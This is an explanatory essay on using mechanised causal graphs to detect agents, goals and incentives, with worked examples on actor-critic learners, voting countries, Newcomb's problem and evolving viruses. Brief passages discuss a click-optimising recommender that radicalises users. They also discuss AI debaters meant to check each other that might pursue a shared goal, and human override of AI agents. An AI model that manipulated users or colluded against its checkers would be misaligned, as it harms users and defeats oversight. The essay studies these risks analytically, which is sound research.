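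In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were inaccurate. The researchers estimated the best result within its abilities by testing how well it could work out the height of a single block. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when finding the height was its only task, and most scored below 1. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. Everitt and colleagues also tested only goals stated in the prompt. A model that takes few measurements may have learned in training to finish quickly, in which case it is balancing two goals.

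This score alone can't show whether a system adapts. A clockwork mouse that always turns right gets the cheese 70% of the time when the cheese is usually on the right. The best possible result is also 70% and the random result is 50%, so the mouse scores 1. If somebody then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse's success rate falls to 30% and its score to −1. We would need to compare scores before and after a change to tell it apart from a real mouse.

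### Shared goals and indirect goals

The method in *Discovering Agents* can also go wrong when there are several agents. It connects each decision to the utilities it can affect, and assumes that each connected group corresponds to one agent. Kenton and colleagues give two examples where this assumption is false.

In an assistance game, a human and a robot take turns to act, and both want to satisfy the human's preferences. Only the human knows these preferences, so the robot has to infer them from the human's choices. Changing the mechanism of the shared utility can change the decision rules of both. Terminal edges therefore connect all the decisions to the same utility, and the method identifies only one agent. Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is correct and the error comes from how the method groups decisions. They suggest that it might help to check whether the mechanism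 edges among a group's decision rules form a loop. A single agent that remembers enough can plan its decisions one at a time, starting with the last, so its decision rules needn't form a loop.

The method merges two agents into one, which can give a wrong prediction depending on how the agents reason. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a utility of 2 if they both choose 1, a utility of 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. But two agents who each play a best response to the other may both choose 0, because neither can do better by changing alone.

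The prediction is right if each agent follows what Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, choosing as if the other agent will respond to its choice. Each then sees that choosing 1 leads to a utility of 2, so both choose 1. But if the agents got 2 for choosing differently and nothing for choosing the same, the two actions would look equally good to each agent, and they might both choose 0 and get nothing.

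The method can treat two agents with opposite goals as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine one agent who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another who wants as few as possible. Giving each agent its own utility node would be a mistake, because the two utilities are different ways of valuing the same number, and no physical change can alter how one depends on the bicycles without affecting the other. But if the model has only one node for the number of bicycles, terminal edges connect it to both agents' decisions, so the method merges the agents.

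The other failure involves an agent whose decision affects its utility only through someone else's response. Suppose a museum decides each day whether to open a special room, and opening it costs the museum nothing. A visitor decides whether to come without knowing whether the room is open that day. Seeing the room is worth 10 to the visitor and travelling costs 6, so the visitor comes if the museum's rule is to open the room on more than 60% of days. A sponsor pays the museum for each visit.

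Opening the room today doesn't affect whether the visitor comes today, so no path runs from the museum's decision to its income. The museum's decision rule does affect its income, because the visitor's rule depends on the museum's rule. But Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent takes the others' rules as given. A museum that does so has no reason to prefer one rule to another and never responds to changes in the sponsor's payments. The method therefore classifies both the museum's decision and its income as chance nodes.

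A museum that cared about its reputation would open the room often, and would stop if the sponsor began paying for empty galleries instead. It is an agent by the ordinary meaning of the definition, but the experiments might not reveal this. To test whether the museum's rule responds to the payments, experimenters hold every other mechanism fixed, including the visitor's rule. A museum that knew it could not change the visitor's rule would have no reason to respond.

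### The actor and the critic

Some reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is minus the squared difference between that estimate and the actual reward. Neither part has the reward as its utility, but the system as a whole seems to pursue it.

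Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, which lead to state 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.7 respectively, and otherwise to state 0. The probability of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. An accurate critic's estimates are

action 0: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

action 1: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66

The actor therefore chooses action 1. Swapping the two states' rewards changes the critic's estimates to 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. But if the experimenters hold the estimates at 0.26 and 0.66 during the swap, the actor keeps choosing action 1, because the rewards affect it only through the critic.

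The critic's rule responds to the mechanisms of the state and the reward, while the actor's rule responds to the critic's. Kenton and colleagues find two separate groups of terminal edges, one connecting the actor to its utility and the other connecting the critic to its own, so their method correctly identifies two agents. They warn against modelling the critic as an agent and the actor as an ordinary part of its environment, because that model suggests the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

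They also propose a simpler model with a single agent, which chooses an action in order to get the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is legitimate. They say that a high-level model is a mechanised abstraction of a low-level one if

P(τ(V) given intervention y) = P(V* given intervention ω(y))

where V and V* are the variables of the low-level and high-level models, τ translates values from one model to the other, and ω translates interventions on mechanisms. In other words, we get the same probabilities whether we intervene in the low-level model and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and make it in the high-level model. The abstraction is strong if every possible setting of the high-level mechanisms corresponds to some low-level intervention.

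Their Proposition 17 states that the single-agent model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the actor and critic, and that its agent plays a best response with the reward as its utility. The proof substitutes the critic's rule into the actor's. The actor chooses the action with the higher estimate, and each estimate equals that action's expected reward, so the two together choose the action with the higher expected reward. This is true for any probabilities of the states and rewards.

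The proof assumes that the critic is right about both actions, but the critic's utility alone doesn't guarantee this. If the actor always chose action 0, the critic would lose nothing by estimating 0.1 for action 1. The actor would then have no reason to switch, and the system would collect a reward 26% of the time when it could collect one 66% of the time. In practice, the actor has to try both actions during training.

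The simpler model also has no variable for the critic's estimates. Either model can predict how the system will respond to different rewards, but someone who plans to tamper with the critic needs the two-agent model.

### Groups whose parts don't adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues have a first result on when a group cannot form an agent. It concerns variables with independent mechanisms. A mechanism is independent if it keeps one setting whatever the settings of all the others, which is the influence claim applied to a single variable. A sprinkler timer that nothing else can reset has an independent mechanism, whereas Mr Jones's decision rule does not.

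Their Proposition 16 concerns a high-level variable that stands for a group of low-level ones, in a model that is a strong mechanised abstraction. The variable cannot be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

1. Every variable in the group has an independent mechanism.
2. Different low-level values of the group's inputs remain different in the high-level model.

The proof compares any two settings of the other high-level mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting results from some low-level intervention. The group's mechanisms are the same under both interventions, so the group responds to its inputs the same way. The second condition ensures that translating the inputs doesn't hide or mix up any of them, so the high-level variable also responds to its inputs the same way. A non-trivial agent would have to behave differently in at least one pair of settings.

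A fan that comes on only on hot days shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose a high-level model describes both mild and hot days as "warm". If 20% of warm days are hot, the fan is on for 20% of warm days, and if the climate changes so that 60% are hot, it is on for 60%. In the high-level model, the fan's rule seems to have responded to the climate, although its real rule has not changed. Without the second condition, the fan would count as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility.

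Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help show that AI systems meant to check one another, such as two language models debating in front of a judge, aren't pursuing a shared goal. Proposition 16 would offer little reassurance. Language models with fixed weights satisfy the first condition if we treat everything they read as an input. But the second condition then requires the high-level model to keep every potentially relevant difference in what they read. A simple summary of the debate would omit most of these differences, and the pair could then appear to adapt as the fan did. The proposition also doesn't apply if the models are still learning.

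### Countries as agents

We often talk about countries as if they were agents, for example when we say that a country wants to pollute less. Jørgensen and colleagues tested this way of speaking in a simulation with 5 countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Polluting more brings a benefit at first, but the costs grow faster than the benefit. The researchers then reduced the citizens' values of a by different amounts, as a tax or a public campaign might.

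Their high-level model replaces the citizens with five agents, one for each country, whose utilities have the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to citizens' preferences to predict how those changes would affect each country's preferences. They then tested its predictions of pollution on 500 new sets, assuming that each country plays a best response to the others. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

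The tests covered three voting systems. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. In median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under random dictator, one citizen chosen at random decides. The table shows the average error in predicting pollution, added up over the five countries.

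| Voting system | Change in error | Baseline | Countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 9.3% higher | 4.645 | 5.077 |
| Median | 88.6% lower | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| VCG | 95.0% lower | 1.254 | 0.062 |

The VCG result is unsurprising, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives another utility of the same form, so a country under this system is exactly equivalent to an agent in the high-level model. The remaining error comes from the neural network's predictions. The median result is more informative, because there was no guarantee that a country ruled by its median voter would behave like an agent with this kind of utility.

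A smaller example shows why the random dictator is hard to predict. Suppose a country has three citizens whose preferred levels of pollution are 1, 2 and 6, and ignore the other countries. If the citizens' values of b are equal, VCG voting gives the average, 3, and median voting gives 2. A random dictator gives 1, 2 or 6. Even the best single prediction, 2, is wrong by about 1.7 on average.

Once we know who the dictator is, the country in this example behaves like an agent with that citizen's utility. So the poor result shows only that a model with one fixed set of preferences per country can't predict which goals a country with a random dictator will have. It doesn't show that such a country has no goals. The simulation is also weak evidence about real countries, whose citizens have more complicated preferences and vote less rationally.

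### Whether goals depend on the observer

Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as an agent when doing so predicts its behaviour. This raises the question of whether having a goal is a fact about a system or just a convenient way for an observer to describe it.

The clearest reason for doubt is that anything counts as an agent if its utility can be constant. Abel and colleagues connect this to an old result about inferring rewards from behaviour, that a reward of zero in every situation is consistent with any behaviour. More specific goals can be just as empty. For example, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C has the goal of doing so. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple explanations or ones that make useful predictions. Abel and colleagues think the choice of principle is up to the observer.

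Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise the definition in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which says a variable is goal-directed towards a utility to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises that utility. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one wandering at random. They raise the same problem for a stone, which can't move at all, though they accept that the definition may already exclude it.

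The adaptation criterion deals with both cases, because it concerns what would happen if somebody changed the situation. If the experimenters put cheese in the maze and let the mice learn where it is, one mouse will go towards it and the other will keep wandering. The stone will not move, wherever they put the cheese.

In another of their examples, two mice compete for the same cheese, and each can see what the other decides even though they move at the same time. An ordinary causal graph of this situation contains a loop, so the usual factorisation fails. If the mice do move simultaneously, each can react only to what it expects the other to do, not to the other's actual move. A mechanised graph can represent this as a loop between the mice's decision rules, which Kenton and colleagues allow. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the calculations quickly become impractical, since the time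 needed to solve such games can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Their most persuasive objection is that goals can always be more specific. A mouse that goes towards cheese might want any cheese, this particular piece, or just the protein in it. Experimenters can separate these possibilities by offering a different piece or removing the protein, but each experiment leaves finer distinctions untested. The same is true of Mr Jones, who might want green grass or only want his neighbours to see it. No finite set of experiments can therefore identify a single goal. Experiments can still rule goals out, and observers who run the same experiments should rule out the same goals.

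## When mechanisms other than decision rules respond

Under decision-only dependence, a mechanism can respond to other mechanisms only if it is a decision rule. But a statistical model changes when engineers refit it to new data, and a species' traits change when its environment does. It isn't obvious that either change is a decision.

### A recommender that optimises predicted clicks

In the recommender example, the system's posts affect users' opinions, and posts and opinions together affect clicks. The worry is that the system will push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to please. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a learning algorithm's early recommendations polarised users, and its later ones succeeded more consistently by catering to that polarisation.

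Suppose, with invented numbers, that every user starts with moderate views, and the recommender shows each user either mild or provocative posts for a month. Moderate users click on 50% of mild posts and 30% of provocative ones. But the first few provocative posts give extreme views to 60% of the users who see them, and extreme users click on 80% of provocative posts. If we ignore those first few posts, the click rate for provocative posts is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. This is higher than the 50% for mild posts, so the recommender chooses provocative ones.

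Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can influence its utility by way of X. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, make this exact. For every optimal policy, there must be a situation pa that the agent might face and an alternative action d such that

E(U_{X_d} | pa) ≠ E(U | pa)

Here U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual choice. In the example, the alternative d is to show mild posts, which would have left users moderate. Moderate users click on provocative posts 30% of the time instead of 60%, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions.

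We can often rule out such an incentive from the graph alone. Carey and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision allows an incentive on X only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. If there is such a path, at least one model with that graph has the incentive.

To make the recommender safer, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The prediction, which serves as the utility U, uses only the posts D and a record R of the user's initial opinion I. Let O be the user's opinion after seeing the posts. The arrows are I → R, I → O, R → D, D → O, R → U and D → U. No arrow leaves O, so no path runs from the posts through the later opinion to the utility, and the graph shows no incentive to change the user's opinion.

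Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on where the predictions come from. Engineers often fit a click model to data from past users, whose opinions had already changed in response to the posts they saw. In the example, the model would predict that users who start out moderate click on 60% of provocative posts. If users then became harder to influence, so that provocative posts gave only 20% of them extreme views, the click rate for these posts would fall to 40%. The refitted model would predict 40% for provocative posts and 50% for mild ones, so the recommender would switch to mild posts.

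An accurate model of this kind predicts the click rate that each type of post will get. A recommender that optimises the model's predictions therefore chooses the same posts as one that optimises actual clicks, so the redesign removes an arrow from the graph without changing the system's behaviour.

### What the plain graph leaves out

The mechanised graph shows the problem as the path M_O → M_U → M_D. How users react to posts affects the click model, which in turn affects the recommender's decision rule.

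Decision-only dependence forbids the edge M_O → M_U because it points into the mechanism of a utility. To test whether the edge is terminal, we first cut O off from its children, then cut U off from its children. Neither has any, so the click model still responds to the change in users after each step. A terminal edge would disappear after the second step, so this edge is non-terminal and the terminal-edge restriction allows it. Adding a node for actual clicks wouldn't change this.

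Kenton and colleagues' method still labels the system correctly. The edge M_U → M_D is terminal, so the method identifies the posts as a decision and predicted clicks as a utility. But the conversion between the two kinds of graph fails. Turning the mechanised graph into an influence diagram and back removes M_O → M_U, the only sign that the recommender adapts to how it influences people. That edge is also missing if an analyst starts from the influence diagram.

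The definition of an instrumental control incentive has the same gap. It depends on what would happen if a user's opinion were different while the click model stayed the same. The predicted click rate would then be 60% whatever the opinion, so there is no incentive by this definition.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust incentives read off the plain graph only when no arrows point into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues restate the condition as requiring that no other mechanism adapts to the relevant intervention. This version allows mechanisms to adapt to irrelevant changes. For example, if engineers refitted the click model only when screen sizes changed, the graph could still be safe to use for studying the recommender's influence on opinions.

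The restated condition is stricter about other agents, because their decision rules count as other mechanisms. Everitt and colleagues point out, for example, that a new source of information can leave an agent worse off if an adversary knows about it and behaves more cautiously as a result.

Carey and colleagues had already warned that the click predictions must not include the effect of changed opinions. They suggest using a model that treats posts as independent, or training the model on users who each saw only one post. Treating posts as independent wouldn't be enough in the example if the data came from people who had seen provocative posts for a month, since the model would still learn a click rate of 60%. Training on single posts would remove the edge M_O → M_U, because the model would predict 30% for provocative posts and 50% for mild ones however easily users change their minds. The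 company would then have to accept a click rate of 50% instead of 60%.

Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that users' opinions are safe. If moderate users clicked on 55% of the first provocative posts they saw, the recommender would choose provocative posts for the clicks alone and radicalise users as a side effect. Carey and colleagues describe this as one variable acting as a proxy for another.

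### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a prediction depends on the player's decision rule. The player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing, and can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the player chooses, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy puts $1 million in the opaque box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty.

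MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, model this with a decision D, a prediction P and a utility U. The object-level arrows are D → U and P → U. There is no causal arrow between D and P, because the choice comes too late to affect the prediction, and changing the prediction wouldn't change the choice. They add the mechanism edge M_D → M_P, so the decision's mechanism affects the prediction only through the prediction's own mechanism.

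If we treat the prediction as a chance node, this edge violates decision-only dependence. Whether it also violates the terminal-edge restriction depends on the predictor. A forecasting machine would keep tracking players' decision rules even if its predictions no longer determined what was in the box, so the edge would be non-terminal, and the restriction would allow it. A human host who predicts only to avoid paying out would stop tracking them, so we should treat the host's prediction as a decision, and then neither assumption fails.

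Decision theories differ in how they use this graph. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects:

E(U | do(D = d), obs)

where obs is what the agent has observed. Intervening on D tells us nothing about M_D or the prediction. Taking both boxes is then worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, however likely it is that the million is there.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action as a piece of news:

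E(U | D = d, obs)

Taking only the opaque box is evidence that the player follows a rule of doing so, and therefore that the predictor foresaw it. If the predictor is equally accurate for both types of player, taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000.

Functional decision theory evaluates a whole decision rule, without taking into account what the agent has observed:

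E(U | do(M_D = m))

Changing the rule changes the prediction, so the averages are again $990,000 and $11,000.

Evidential and functional decision theory disagree if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the player, on seeing it, would leave the $1,000. A player who can already see the million learns nothing more about the prediction by choosing, so followers of evidential decision theory take both boxes, as do followers of causal decision theory. The predictor usually foresees this, so they average about $11,000. Players who commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 whenever they see the million would average $990,010. Followers of functional decision theory behave the same way without committing in advance.

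These results come from choosing a rule and ignoring observations, which MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness. An agent following an updateless version of causal decision theory also takes one box in both versions of the problem. This version differs from functional decision theory only when the dependence between mechanisms is logical instead of physical.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If we physically alter the compiled rule in one copy, the rule in the other stays the same. The rules match because they have a common source, like the two sprinkler timers that a gardening firm gave its standard setting. So the influence claim is true of the copies, but the information claim is false. In functional decision theory, we instead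 imagine that the source code had compiled differently everywhere, which adds an edge from one copy's rule to the other's.

| Decision theory | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both | Takes both | Defects |
| Evidential | Takes one | Takes both | Cooperates |
| Updateless causal | Takes one | Takes one | Defects |
| Functional | Takes one | Takes one | Cooperates |

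MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to discover logical edges by experiment, even in principle. Kenton and colleagues' procedure couldn't find them, because it relies on physical interventions.

The physical edge M_D → M_P is easier to test, and ignoring it leads to wrong forecasts. Suppose that before the predictor studies a player who always takes one box, the player considers switching to a rule of taking both. Someone who held the prediction's mechanism fixed would forecast a gain of $1,000, but the player would lose $979,000 on average. Causal decision theory doesn't make this mistake when it evaluates an action taken after the predictor has filled the boxes. Philosophers dispute whether a player at that point should evaluate the action or the rule.

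It would be hard to tell from the experiments in *Discovering Agents* which theory a player follows. To test whether a player's rule responds to the payoffs, the experimenters fix every other mechanism, including the predictor's. Under all of these theories, a player who knows that the prediction no longer depends on their rule should take both boxes. To tell the theories apart, the experimenters would have to let the predictor respond to the player's rule.

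### Predicting a rule instead of an action

An accurate prediction has to depend on the decision rule rather than the decision. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor forecasts whether the player will take one box. If the player takes one box when the million is missing and both when it is there, any forecast will be wrong. If the prediction depended on the decision, the graph would have a loop among the object-level variables, because the prediction also affects the decision.

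MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast what the player would do on seeing the million. What the player would do is a fact about the player's rule, which exists before the player sees anything. There is therefore no loop, however the prediction depends on the rule and the decision depends on the prediction.

Kenton and colleagues correct a related confusion in an earlier model of AI agents whose actions a human can override. The earlier graph showed the agent's decision rule as an ordinary variable with an information link from the override, which suggests that the agent sees, before acting, whether the human has overridden it. In the corrected graph, a mechanism edge represents the agent knowing how overrides work when it settles its rule, but the agent doesn't know whether one will happen this time.

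### Traits that evolve

Natural selection can make a trait respond to its own effects even though nobody chooses the trait. Suppose a virus has two strains. An infection with the sensitive strain causes an average of 3 − 2.4v new infections, where v is the proportion of people with the vaccine. An infection with the resistant strain causes an average of 2, whatever v is. The resistant strain therefore spreads faster than the sensitive one once more than about 42% of people have the vaccine. The virus population switches strains at this threshold, much as Mr Jones stops watering when unwatered grass is green often enough.

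Selection favours a strain only because of how fast it spreads, so the edge into the trait's mechanism is terminal. The method therefore labels resistance a decision and new infections its utility. As with the thermostat and its designers, the label depends on what the model includes. Vaccinating more people changes how common each set of genes is, but not how an individual virus's genes determine whether it is resistant.

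Evolved traits are therefore counterexamples to the terminal-edge restriction only if "decision" has its ordinary meaning. If we call resistance a decision in the technical sense, we correctly predict that the virus will adapt to a vaccination campaign. This does not imply that an individual virus can adapt, or that the population will adapt quickly. The resistant strain may take many generations to replace the sensitive one.

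This use of the word doesn't require any special power in living things. *Biological agency* criticises biologists and philosophers who hold that natural selection and bodily mechanisms cannot explain the agency of organisms. The terminal edge in the virus example is compatible with that criticism, because selection produces that edge.

The label also leaves open whose goal the trait serves. Suppose short trees surrounded by short trees produce 10 seeds each, and a tall tree among them produces 12 because it gets more light. Among tall trees, a short tree produces 4 seeds and a tall one 7. Tall trees always do better than their short neighbours, so they take over, and the average falls from 10 seeds to 7. Growing tall is a best response if the utility is the number of seeds a single tree produces and we hold its neighbours' heights fixed. Someone who assumed the utility was the forest's total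 number of seeds would wrongly predict short trees.

Some traits are counterexamples to decision-only dependence even on the technical meaning of "decision". Suppose one gene makes a plant's flowers red and also helps its roots survive frost, and the colour affects nothing. Colder winters then make red flowers more common. The mechanism for colour has responded to the weather, so decision-only dependence implies that colour is a decision. But colour has no effects, so its mechanism can't have responded because of them. The edge representing this response is therefore non-terminal, and the terminal-edge method correctly labels colour a chance node.

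### Utilities that logic connects

Mechanisms can also depend on each other because two variables describe the same thing. For example, Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents with opposite goals for the number of bicycles. If N is that number, we might draw two utility nodes, with U₁ = N and U₂ = −N.

Suppose there are 8 bicycles, and we use the truncated factorisation to set U₁ to 5. The formula changes U₁ and leaves the other mechanisms alone, so U₂ is still −8. There would then have to be both 5 bicycles and 8. The formula assigns probability 1 to this impossible outcome because it assumes that we can change one utility without changing the other.

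Jørgensen and colleagues call the relationship between a utility and the variables it is defined over constitutive instead of causal, and say that drawing nodes for both would violate the independence of mechanisms. The two are linked by definition, as a number is to its negative, so no tool could separate them. The lever and rack of Cartwright's toaster can't be moved separately either, but somebody could unbolt them. Kenton and colleagues give the compatible advice that no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another.

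This case violates other assumptions besides the limits on mechanism edges. Kenton and colleagues' theorem requires that experimenters can make each variable follow any function of its parents, but nobody can do that to U₁ without also changing U₂. Their procedure for finding arrows also requires holding all but two variables fixed. So the experiments that should reveal the agents' goals can't be run.

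Jørgensen and colleagues solve this problem by making utilities functions instead of nodes. The graph then contains only N, and we describe the agents by two functions, u₁(n) = n and u₂(n) = −n. This removes the impossible interventions. But the graph no longer shows what each agent wants, so we have to work out which function best explains how each agent responds.

The independence assumption is safe for a utility node that stands for a separate physical event, such as whether a mouse gets its cheese. Experimenters can move the cheese, and a second mouse's meal is a different event. Two investors' opinions of one company's profits are less clearly separate, as in the bicycle example.

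### Adding the process that selects or fits

Many of these violations disappear if we model the process that makes the mechanism respond. The recommender's click model responds to users because somebody fits it to be accurate. We can add the fitted model as a variable F, chosen by a fitting process whose utility is minus the squared difference between predicted and actual clicks. F is then a decision, and the edge from users' reactions points into its decision rule, so decision-only dependence holds again.

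Kenton and colleagues argue that we often need to include the process that created a system to detect goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. The enlarged recommender graph supports this argument because it shows a reason for the click model to respond, whereas the smaller graph contained only an unexplained edge.

But it doesn't make the graphical test for incentives reliable. The recommender's utility is the predicted clicks, and there is still no path to it from the posts through users' opinions. The path through opinions leads to actual clicks, which matter to the fitting process. The recommender and the fitting process now resemble the actor and the critic, and the test again finds no incentive for the recommender to influence opinions. Kenton and colleagues' condition is satisfied, since no arrows point into non-decision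 mechanisms, but they also say that such systems need a new incentive concept that covers the agents' joint influence. Everitt and colleagues' restated condition is a clearer warning here, because the fitting process's decision rule is another mechanism that adapts.

We can also model the process over time. Past users' opinions affect their clicks, engineers fit the model to those clicks, and the model affects which posts the next users see. Each of these effects is an ordinary arrow running forward in time. Beretta argues that a static causal model can be a compressed description of such a process, showing where the system settles after an intervention but not how it gets there.

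When users become harder to influence, the old click model still predicts a 60% click rate for provocative posts, so the recommender keeps showing them and gets 40%. It switches to mild posts, and gets 50%, only after the click model is refitted. The static mechanised graph describes only the outcome after the refit, so it can't be used to forecast what happens before then.

Even that outcome may depend on the system's history. Once the recommender shows only mild posts, it collects no new data about provocative ones. If users became easy to influence again, the model would still predict a 40% click rate for provocative posts, although the actual rate would now be 60%. The recommender could therefore show the same users either kind of post. A single edge from users' reactions to the click model can't represent this dependence on history, so it is adequate only if the recommender keeps showing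 both kinds.

Larger models take more work to test. The recommender's five variables and their mechanisms form 90 ordered pairs to test for arrows. Adding the fitted model, actual clicks and the fitting process's utility, each with its own mechanism, raises this to 240. We also have to be able to measure and change every new variable, and a company may not keep records of how its click model has changed. For the virus, we would need to track both strains and the people they infect.

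Adding variables to a model can also hide the agent. MacDermott and colleagues show that an ordinary causal graph can represent Newcomb's problem if we add a variable for the player's predisposition, which causes both the choice and the prediction. No mechanism then has to respond to any other. But the player's decision rule has become an ordinary variable, so a method that identifies agents by the edges between mechanisms would find none.

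There is also no natural point to stop adding processes. Engineers choose how to fit the click model, managers choose the engineers, and competition between companies affects which managers keep their jobs. A practical rule is to include a process if it could respond to the change we're considering within the period we want to forecast. If engineers refit the click model once a year, we could treat it as fixed when forecasting next week's clicks, but we would have to include the refitting in a forecast covering several years.
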